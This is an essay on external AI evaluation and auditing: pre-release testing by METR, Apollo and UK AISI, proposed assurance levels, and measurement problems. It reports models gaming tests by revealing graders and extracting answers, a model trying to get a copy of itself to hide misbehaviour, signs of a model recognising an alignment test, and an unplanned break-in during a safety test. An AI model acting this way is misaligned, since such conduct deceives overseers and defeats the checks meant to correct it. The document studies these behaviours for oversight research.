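# Whether external AI evaluation can scale to deeper oversight of more capable systems

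## What outside evaluators do now, and what deeper oversight would add

In third-party AI evaluation, a private or governmental organisation outside an AI developer assesses that developer's models or practices. It focuses mainly on frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models at or near the most capable level. Most of it happens in the days or weeks before a company releases a new model. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as finding flaws in software or answering hard questions about virology, then tell the developer, and often the public, what it managed to do.

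Expectations have since grown. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Judging a company's practices is a larger job than testing its latest model. It is unclear whether the staff, methods and access developed for pre-release testing can support that larger job, and the answer depends a good deal on what evaluators do now.

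### From 2023 to the autumn of 2026

Outside evaluation is about three and a half years old. In March 2023 ARC Evals, a team within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, reported on tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team became an independent nonprofit called METR that December, a month after the British government began building its own testing team. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one METR model evaluation in 2023, three in 2024, nine in 2025 and only two in 2026. Other work took their place. In October 2025, according to the log in METR's *Updates*, METR reviewed a developer's risk report for the first time. Such a report is a company's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are and how well its safeguards work. METR published four more of these reviews between March and early November 2026. It also published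 accounts of two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company.

Capabilities improved quickly over the same period. METR measures them by time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. At a 50 per cent success rate, GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Ten months later, METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the estimate was so uncertain that METR did not consider it a robust measurement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the abilities that matter for AI research were still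 "improving rapidly" and had become harder to measure.

### Who does the testing

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Six of them come up again and again:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how well models carry out long software and research tasks on their own. It takes no payment from developers, though they give it free access to models.
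- Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their overseers or deliberately underperform.
- Transluce is a nonprofit AI research organisation whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit, measures how much a model could help someone misuse biology.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests for chemical, biological and hacking risks, for autonomy, and for the strength of safeguards.
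- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart. In the system card (the document a developer publishes with a new model) for a February 2026 release, Anthropic listed biological red teaming with CAISI, meaning attempts by experts to draw dangerous help out of the model.

### One evaluation from start to finish

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November 2025. METR tested it before the release and published a dated log, so the case is easy to follow.

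METR first signed a standard non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI and agreed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text, because OpenAI would be sharing confidential details. METR understood this review as a check for trade secrets and reported that it did not change any of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR disclosed this and warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

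On 4 November METR got an early checkpoint, a saved version of the model from before it was final, and the next day it got a connection that also showed the model's reasoning text. It received a second checkpoint on 7 November, which OpenAI confirmed as the final one on the 11th. On the 12th OpenAI reported a bug that might have distorted the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. Except for some results on the early checkpoint, all the results METR published date from after that notice. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary draft on the 14th and published on the 19th.

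A schedule like this works only if the tasks exist beforehand. METR used 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Contractors had already completed most of them, so METR had an estimate of how long each takes a skilled person. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which UK AISI wrote before it took its current name in February 2025, describes more advance preparation. The institute's staff design the tests and draft the format of the report before they receive the model.

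The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. METR allowed each attempt 32 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), its largest budget up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also replaced its own supporting software with that of OpenAI's Codex product and got worse results. Larger budgets make much more difference on other tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises, ten times as many tokens raised performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the scores are a lower bound on what the model can do.

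Refusals can also hide a model's abilities. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers two versions of the model. The version meant for launch refused outright to design genetic sequences that would evade the screening systems of commercial DNA suppliers. A "railfree" version, which lacks both the external filters and the trained habit of refusing, reliably found a known but inconvenient method that evaded a commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts. SecureBio would not have discovered this ability by testing only the launch version.

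Scoring took human judgement as well as software, because models sometimes pass a test by exploiting a bug in it. METR ran an automatic monitor over 385 attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The monitor flagged 27, and staff who read those confirmed 14 as cheating and re-scored them as failures. METR then fitted a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the tasks take humans. The curve crosses 50 per cent at 2 hours 42 minutes (95 per cent confidence interval: 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) and 80 per cent at about half an hour. If METR had counted the cheating as success, the 50 per cent figure would have been about 3 hours 50 minutes.

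To judge risk from the time horizon, METR projected the trend six months ahead. Its worst case was about 13 and a half hours by April 2026, and it argued that even 20 hours would fall short of what a model needs to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to keep itself running outside human control. The argument also relied on a checklist that OpenAI had filled in. OpenAI stated that it had put no direct pressure on the model in training to hide misaligned reasoning, knew of no evidence against METR's core results, and did not rely on the model for critical safety work. METR itself measured the model's ability, but it did not verify OpenAI's answers and assumed that they were true.

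Developers decide whether to release their models, and no law currently requires them to consult an outsider. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, describes how they usually decide. The company assesses whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons. If it has, the company adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside findings can inform both judgements.

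External evaluators' findings can be only loosely linked to a developer's decisions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) stated that the model was far from substituting for the company's own researchers and engineers, and that external testing had produced consistent findings. METR (2026) had examined that subject and described its work as preliminary. It used five tasks over ten business days, Anthropic was free to review and edit the text, and METR did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

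Ten business days is not short by recent standards. SecureBio said publicly that it had agreed on five for OpenAI's Astra model and received four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, a substantially new system often needs 20 or more. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists three working days for UK AISI with Claude Opus 4.6. The list is only a rough guide, because miclchen collected the figures from company documents with the help of an AI model and some spot checks. Apollo Research declined to issue a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken significantly more time. UK AISI's early plan allowed a few days for its lightest, fully automated tests and several weeks for the most thorough ones, which add expert red teaming and sometimes trials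 with human participants. Three days therefore leave room for only the lightest tests, unless the institute has already worked on an earlier, similar model.

### What an evaluator can see, and what it can judge

Black-box access lets evaluators only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them examine or alter the model's internal computations. Much current practice falls between the two. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a railfree version and the raw reasoning text. This is much more than a customer gets, but it did not let METR examine the computations that produced the text. UK AISI has asked for permission to train the model further and for regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers.

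The purpose of an evaluation matters as much as what the evaluator can see. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries, while an alignment assessment examines what it tends to do, and whether it follows its developer's intentions when it could do otherwise. Honestly completing a hard task proves that a model can do it, but behaving well in a test is much weaker evidence of how a model tends to behave, since it may have recognised the test. Apollo Research encountered this problem when it tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by indicating to the model that high scores might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model answered everything correctly on both sets of questions. But Apollo also read the reasoning text, and in 52 per cent of the samples with this threat it found moderate or stronger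 signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the samples without the threat.

Both inquiries concern a model, whereas company-level assessment examines the developer's safeguards, monitoring, reasoning about risk, and internal deployment (the use of a model for the company's own work, often before its public release). When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it the unredacted text. METR's task was to judge whether the report's argument held up, which no test score can settle.

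### Volume, difficulty and depth

Scaling up evaluation can mean increasing its volume, difficulty or depth. Volume means more models tested, more often, by more organisations, and more money and staff increase it fairly directly. Difficulty means tests that still measure something when models get stronger, and developing them takes research. This is hard to get right. For example, METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. Depth means examining not only the finished model but also its training, its use inside the company, the safeguards around it and the company's decisions. That requires the developer's consent or a law that makes consent unnecessary.

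A testing regime can include many tests and still lack depth, as the testing of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR and SecureBio both examined the model around its release in June 2026, with access to its reasoning text or to versions without guardrails. METR saw the model cheat quite openly, and OpenAI told METR about incidents from internal use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR drew some comfort from this, arguing that a company that catches and reports such incidents would probably catch worse ones.

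If the next model cheats less and no such incidents turn up, the test results won't show whether training made it better behaved or taught it to avoid the monitors. Even if OpenAI invited ten more evaluators to run ten times as many tasks through the same connection, the two explanations would be just as hard to separate. METR concluded that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot determine which is right, because that "requires deep access to internal systems". An outsider would have to see what the training rewarded, what the model did in daily use inside the company, and what the monitoring missed.

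## The arguments for expanding current evaluation and for redesigning it

METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol leaves open how outsiders could get deep access to a company's internal systems. One answer, the capacity-building argument, is to expand the testing that evaluators already do and gradually build it into stronger oversight. The opposing view, the wrong-object argument, is that pre-release testing examines the wrong thing at the wrong time, so expanding it would leave the largest risks unexamined.

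### The capacity-building argument

As a set of premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Deeper oversight will need skilled testers, workable contracts, secure ways of handling company secrets, and developers who are used to having outsiders around.
2. These things take a long time to build, and nobody can produce them at short notice after an accident or a new law.
3. Pre-release testing builds them now, with the developers' consent.
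4. Once a voluntary practice is normal, lawmakers can more easily require it.
5. Therefore, expanding pre-release testing today makes deeper oversight more achievable later.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept much of this in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes auditing AI companies as a whole. They call today's third-party assessment a foundation to build on, and they expect early norms on access and disclosure to shape what formal oversight can realistically require. Some of them have a stake in the proposal because they work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could expect to carry out such audits.

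METR's early work with Anthropic gives some support to premise 2. Anthropic said the work required significant science and engineering support on its side. In a comment on the LessWrong post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone who had apparently worked on METR's side explained why. METR wanted steady, fast access to a model while Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that served it, and both organisations were growing so quickly that the contact people kept changing. Problems like these have little to do with AI safety, and practice is the obvious way to fix them.

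Premise 4 also has an example. No rule required METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, now provides for independent review in some cases, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This commitment applies only to "highly capable" models, a very high bar, and only if Anthropic considers that it has significantly redacted the report.

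### The wrong-object argument

The opposing case appears in METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a post of January 2025. Its reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. Testing before sale suits products such as cars and toys, because the main danger is to the people who use them.
2. A powerful AI model can harm the public before anyone outside the company uses it.
3. A test shortly before release comes after that danger has begun, and it does not examine the security and monitoring that should contain it.
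4. Therefore, oversight has to start earlier and cover more than the finished model.

METR gave three ways premise 2 could come true. Thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Employees could secretly misuse the model. Or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. A company can end the dangers of internal use by stopping that use, but thieves can still steal a trained model when nobody is running it.

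METR therefore recommended that developers forecast a model's abilities before training it, and test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wanted them to secure the weights, monitor internal use, publish how they make these decisions and protect whistleblowers. METR thought everything besides pre-release testing was getting too little attention. It still wanted developers to do that testing, which it thought was probably necessary and could prevent many harms, such as criminals using a public model for hacking.

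In its report on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, METR wrote that its tests could not rule out all large-scale risks, partly because pre-deployment evaluation does not address internal deployment. Later that year, in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR described a different approach. It planned to regularly assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, and to combine the results into public assessments of the entire industry.

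Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, went further in 2026. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote on X, adding that a smart misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal evaluations. Axios quoted the remark in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The idea was no longer hypothetical, because a week before the article was published, OpenAI's models had broken into the company Hugging Face during a safety test. It also limits METR's first remedy, since if harm can happen during the test itself, testing earlier helps only when the evaluator can contain the model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

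Brundage and colleagues give a more general version of the wrong-object argument. An auditor can be right about the thing examined and still wrong about the company, which they call an abstraction error. They describe four kinds:

- The auditor examines the flagship product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the system in use.
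- Each component is safe alone, but an agent that chains many steps together is not.
- The public interface is well defended, while the computers that store the weights are not.

None of these depends on a model scheming against its overseers.

### Four levels of assurance

Both arguments depend on how much an examination can establish. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. At higher levels, the auditor directly checks more of what it would otherwise take on trust.

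**An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit** usually takes a few weeks, and at most a few months. The auditor tests several versions of one system through an API (the connection through which software sends inputs to a model), can switch off its safety filters, and sees its reasoning text and the probabilities behind its word choices. The company also provides an organisation chart, an overview of its safeguards, some internal documents and interviews with key staff. The auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them, including its account of how it trained the model. The auditor could reasonably conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That finding soon goes out of date and supports few conclusions about the rest of the company.

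The authors place the best current practice at AAL-1, which they recommend as the minimum for all frontier AI. They count METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples. Such reviews are possible but not yet done consistently. As of December 2025, most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders re-examine them.

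**AAL-2, moderate assurance,** takes months. The auditor gets "grey-box" access (some view of the model's internals), samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated computing power, and the unredacted safety documents. It interviews staff in several departments and repeats some of the company's own tests. It still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it. The auditor could conclude that it had reproduced the company's capability tests and the company had followed its own release procedure for this model. It could catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a sustained cover-up.

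The authors propose AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought it could be ready by early or mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and procedures to protect intellectual property, both of which were missing.

At **AAL-3, high assurance,** the auditor works with the company for several years. The auditor has white-box access to every model, sees the training data and relevant internal communications, and may examine any system, process or decision. Automatic monitoring is continuous, and someone other than the company must pay for the audit. The auditor still has to trust that the monitoring works and that at least one of the auditors involved is honest and competent. The auditor could conclude that the company had done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

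At **AAL-4, very high assurance,** auditors assume that the company may be trying hard to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, equipment in the data centres proves what software the company is running, and whistleblowers can earn rewards. The authors compare this to verifying an arms control treaty, and think that cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety might require it. The auditors have to take very little on trust, mainly that nobody has found a completely new way of evading the checks or a flaw in well-studied cryptography. They could conclude that the company had kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion.

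The authors judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They guessed that AAL-3 could become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. Three problems would have to be solved first.

The hardest requirement is completeness, because an auditor has to know that nothing important is missing, yet someone could carry a model's weights out of a building on a USB stick. A company can also change its systems in minutes, so keeping an audit valid requires continuous monitoring. Finally, the information auditors most need is often what the company most needs to protect. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried out software that lets both sides keep their secrets during an evaluation, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, still need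 too much computing for use at this scale. For AAL-4, researchers would also have to attack the verification tools to learn whether a company could make them give false results.

The authors estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They describe these estimates as very uncertain.

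### One claim at each level

If a company claims that a model was not used internally before its risk review, pre-release testing cannot check the claim, because the model's outputs do not show whether it is true. Brundage and colleagues do not discuss this claim, but the kinds of evidence they list for each level suggest how an auditor would have to approach it.

| Level | Evidence the auditor would need | How the claim could still be false |
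|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A signed statement from the company, the dated risk review, and interviews with key staff | The statement is mistaken or untrue |
| AAL-2 | Samples of usage logs and computing records to compare with the date of the review, and interviews with engineers who might have used the model | The use took place in a system outside the sample, or someone altered the logs |
| AAL-3 | Complete records in which tampering would show, live monitoring of internal systems, and access to relevant staff messages | Someone compromised the monitoring, or several people colluded |
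| AAL-4 | Proof from the hardware of what it ran, surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and checks by independent teams | Someone used a method of evasion unknown to the designers of the system |

The auditor would first have to settle what counts as use. If an early version of the model helped write code for its own training, the company might call that development rather than use. The auditor would also need records of who had access to the model. A company's total computing figures would show a big training run, but not ten employees trying out a new model, because they use very little computing power.

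The levels differ more sharply in timing. An auditor who arrives two weeks before release can collect a signed statement and, with enough time and cooperation, sample old logs, but cannot monitor the months that have already passed. AAL-3 requires monitoring to be running before the model is first usable, so extra effort in the usual pre-release window could not achieve that level.

### Access or capacity: an exchange from 2024

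Premise 3 of the capacity-building argument assumes that practice is what evaluators lack. In 2024, people from Anthropic and METR disagreed about this in an online discussion, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. A critic had complained that the company's revised policy left the important decisions to the chief executive and one other officer, and that strong third-party auditing would be more ambitious.

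An Anthropic employee replied that no third party known to them could perform such an audit, and called the idea a "fabricated option". The critic answered that secrecy agreements and poor access had hampered METR's earlier work, and that Anthropic could fix both. Someone from METR conceded that it could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice for all the leading companies, but said METR saw the companies' willingness to share access and information as the bigger bottleneck. This was especially true of work that needed few METR staff, such as commenting on a company's draft policy, going through a checklist or placing an observer inside the company.

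METR also suggested that if a company offered proper access and METR was too busy to use it, both should say publicly that the missing evaluation was METR's fault, so that people could tell the two explanations apart.

Each side had an interest in its own answer, but later events support METR's answer for the lighter work. METR's reviews of risk reports and its attacks on monitoring systems depended more on getting permission than on having a large organisation. But METR itself had conceded that there was too little capacity to evaluate every leading company thoroughly, and an AAL-3 audit would require far more people than anything discussed in 2024.

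### What would carry over

Some of the skills developed for pre-release testing would be useful at every level. People who can design tests and draw out a model's hidden abilities could reproduce a company's internal evaluations for AAL-2, or use access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging. They would need colleagues who can do the rest of an auditor's work, which includes interviewing managers, tracing decisions through documents and inspecting computer security. Brundage and colleagues expect teams that combine AI evaluators with accounting, law and security firms under one lead auditor.

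Current evaluation contracts are only partly suited to deeper audits. Evaluators and developers have learned to agree on confidentiality and schedules, and this experience is worth keeping. But a serious audit could not work if the company had the right to block some of the conclusions, as OpenAI did with METR's conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Brundage and colleagues would instead let the company correct factual errors at fixed points, put its responses on the record, and send unresolved disputes to arbitration. They would also have the auditor draw a negative conclusion if the company refused access without a good reason.

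The trust between evaluators and companies is harder to transfer. Today it rests on goodwill, because developers give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. An evaluator in that position may work well with a company on testing but be a poor choice to investigate whether it has hidden something. A defender of capacity-building can reply that companies give deeper access only to evaluators they know, and METR's progress from model tests to reviews of risk reports is some evidence for this. That reply holds as long as the company wants to cooperate, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant for cases in which it may not.

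Security arrangements would need the most rebuilding. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year: attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models, and later someone had systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believed no sensitive information had leaked. An evaluator with white-box access to unreleased models would be a much more attractive target. Developers can fairly object to deeper access on these grounds, and the usual reply is to have auditors work on the company's premises or on devices it controls. That protects the weights but could let the company watch the audit, so Brundage and colleagues want secure environments where the company can neither observe nor influence the tests.

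The wrong-object argument also has a weakness, because it combines two complaints that would take very different amounts of work to address. Evaluators could correct the timing of tests with much of what they already have. The commenter who described METR's difficulties with Anthropic proposed a rule that if at least ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR must be able to use it too. This would tie outside access to internal use instead of public release, and the same staff could run many of the same tests. It would also limit a gap that worries Beth Barnes, METR's founder. She told 80,000 Hours that the difference between the models companies have internally and those that anyone has meaningfully overseen should not become arbitrarily large.

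The commenter thought that companies might agree to the rule. The rule would still be demanding, because evaluators would see more unfinished models, hold more secrets and, after Hugging Face, have to show that they could test such models safely. Correcting what is evaluated is even harder, because an auditor can't learn from an early look at a model who has been using it or whether the company's monitoring works. Answering those questions requires the records, interviews and authority that begin at AAL-2.

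### False comfort and entrenchment

A more serious objection to expanding current testing is that it could do harm by leading the public to believe that someone has checked whether a company is safe, when outsiders have only tested its model. METR has had to correct this impression about its own work. It explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had run informal pilots under secrecy agreements, without enough access for a proper evaluation. It had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect decisions about release. In the 2024 exchange, METR's representative said that it wrote this partly to avoid "safety-washing", or making companies look safer than they were.

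The assurance levels are meant to answer this objection. If a report states its level and lists what the auditor took on trust, readers can see the audit's limits. This is better than a line in a system card about external testing, but it only helps if people read it. Financial auditors have never fully persuaded the public that a clean audit can miss fraud. The word "audit" may add to the misunderstanding, since Brundage and colleagues apply it to AAL-1 while acknowledging that some other fields would not consider such work an audit.

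Light testing could also become permanent. Premise 4 of the capacity-building argument is that early norms shape later law, and this applies equally to weak norms. If lawmakers copy current practice, a company could meet its legal duty with a few days of testing shortly before release, and evaluators whose work depended on that arrangement would have little reason to object. Brundage and colleagues have a related worry, that fixed standards will turn into box-ticking as the technology changes. They propose an independent body to inspect the auditors and keep the standards up to date, but this body would need new laws to have real power.

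The best reply to the fear of entrenchment is that evaluation practice has deepened without any law requiring it, as METR's move beyond informal pilots in the past three years shows. Over the same period, however, companies did not become more generous with access for testing before release. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks, and many share a single connection with strict limits on use. Companies have been willing to grant new kinds of access, but they still decide which kinds and for how long.

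## How test suites have held up as models improved

Even an evaluator with generous access needs tests that separate a strong model from a stronger one. In 2026 the leading models outgrew the best-known tests about as fast as evaluators could extend them. The evidence comes from published evaluations, not controlled experiments, and it has gaps because evaluators changed their tasks along the way and skipped some models. In August 2026, for example, METR had no time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It attributed gaps of this kind to limited capacity.

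### How METR estimates a time horizon

A benchmark score of 70 per cent is hard to interpret in practical terms. METR addressed this problem in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by grading tasks according to how long they take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people timed have about five years' experience on average and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts, and the model attempts each task six times.

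The curve that predicts the model's chance of success is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, h was 2 hours 42 minutes, and success reached 80 per cent on tasks of about half an hour, which implies a β of about 0.8. By the same formula, the model would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. That helps to explain why METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. It would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

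The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the model works, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people. At a 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success still varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the problem, so METR suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would be faster.

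### Where the scale ends

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The extra tasks narrowed the 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which had run from just under two hours to 21 hours, to roughly three to twelve hours. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. If those estimates are 50 per cent too high, horizons in that range will be too high by roughly the same proportion.

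The improvement lasted about three weeks. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explained in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The same month, METR (2026) described even the larger suite as "nearly saturated".

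In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach that range, and its published result is "at least 16 hours".

METR can add longer tasks, but changing the suite also changes the measurements. When it moved to the 228-task version, its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. With older models rated lower and newer ones higher, progress looked faster, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

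The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the talk of a ceiling is exaggerated. He points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite reaches its limit only when models are required to succeed 50 per cent of the time, and still has plenty of room at 80 or 95 per cent. Those higher thresholds are useful for judging whether a model can do a job unsupervised. They are less useful for judging whether it is dangerous, because a hacker whose attack works half the time can try again.

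### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating makes the figures even less certain. METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs and using methods that a task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

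METR calculated the horizon under each possible treatment of these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The results differ so much because the suite has few long tasks, and those tasks largely determine where the curve falls for a strong model. If METR counts the attempts as failures, the long tasks pull the curve down. If it counts them as successes, the curve extends far beyond the suite's longest tasks. Excluding the attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

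It isn't clear how to score a run in which the model cheated. A failing mark can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. A passing mark credits it with software work it didn't do, although breaking out of a test environment is a skill that matters for security.

Whether cheating counts as success has made a bigger difference to the measured time horizon with each of three OpenAI models. Counting it as success raised the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 40 per cent. OpenAI reported that it roughly doubled the horizon of GPT-5.4, from about 6 hours to about 13. It raised the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold. Three models from one company are weak evidence of a general trend, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how much a model cheats.

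Although METR considered none of the three values robust, it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. After its own measurement failed, METR therefore relied partly on the developer's data to judge the risk.

### METR's newer tests

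By September METR was relying on a different mix of evidence. It asked whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. One of METR's five tasks was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used a collection of philosophical and conceptual arguments that people had rated for quality.

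METR had already used the speedrun to measure the expenditure horizon, which has no fixed top score. This is the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement, and the AI is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models, spending up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5's apparent gains were random noise, while Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real speedup of about 1.5 per cent.

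This design avoids one problem with the time horizon, since a better model can always train the network a little faster. METR also did not have to hire people to do the task, because volunteers had already documented 82 improvements. The human side of the comparison is still weak. METR interviewed two contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement, and both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each one per cent of speedup. METR called the resulting cost very uncertain. The speedrun is also a single task, so it covers much less than a suite of 228 tasks.

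On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published an updated time-horizon chart with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. If these second-hand figures are right, METR can now measure time horizons well beyond 16 hours. However, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the human completion times for the longest tasks are estimates, so the new suite may share a weakness with the old one.

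Models did poorly on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In earlier data, the research organisation Epoch AI had found that the measures on which AI progress had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. Developers can train models intensively on such tasks, and evaluators can test them cheaply. A suite made mostly of these tasks will therefore overstate how good models are at everything else.

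### Hacking exercises and the size of the budget

In UK AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated hacking exercises, the model has to carry out a longer chain of actions to attack a computer network. Scores were still rising when the token budget reached 100 million tokens, the most UK AISI tried. Two evaluators could therefore report quite different abilities for the same model on the same range, only because one allowed the model more tokens.

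OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. Suppose an attack costs $400 per attempt and works 5 per cent of the time. Each success then costs $8,000 on average. Many criminals could afford that, even though a 5 per cent success rate looks low.

The software around the model also affects its results. On OpenAI's own ranges, GPT-5.5 did better when this software condensed earlier parts of a long session to keep the relevant information available. To compare models, an evaluator will use the same setup for all of them, but to find the worst a model can do, they should use the best setup for that model. METR's time horizon mainly compares models, and can understate what a well-equipped user would achieve.

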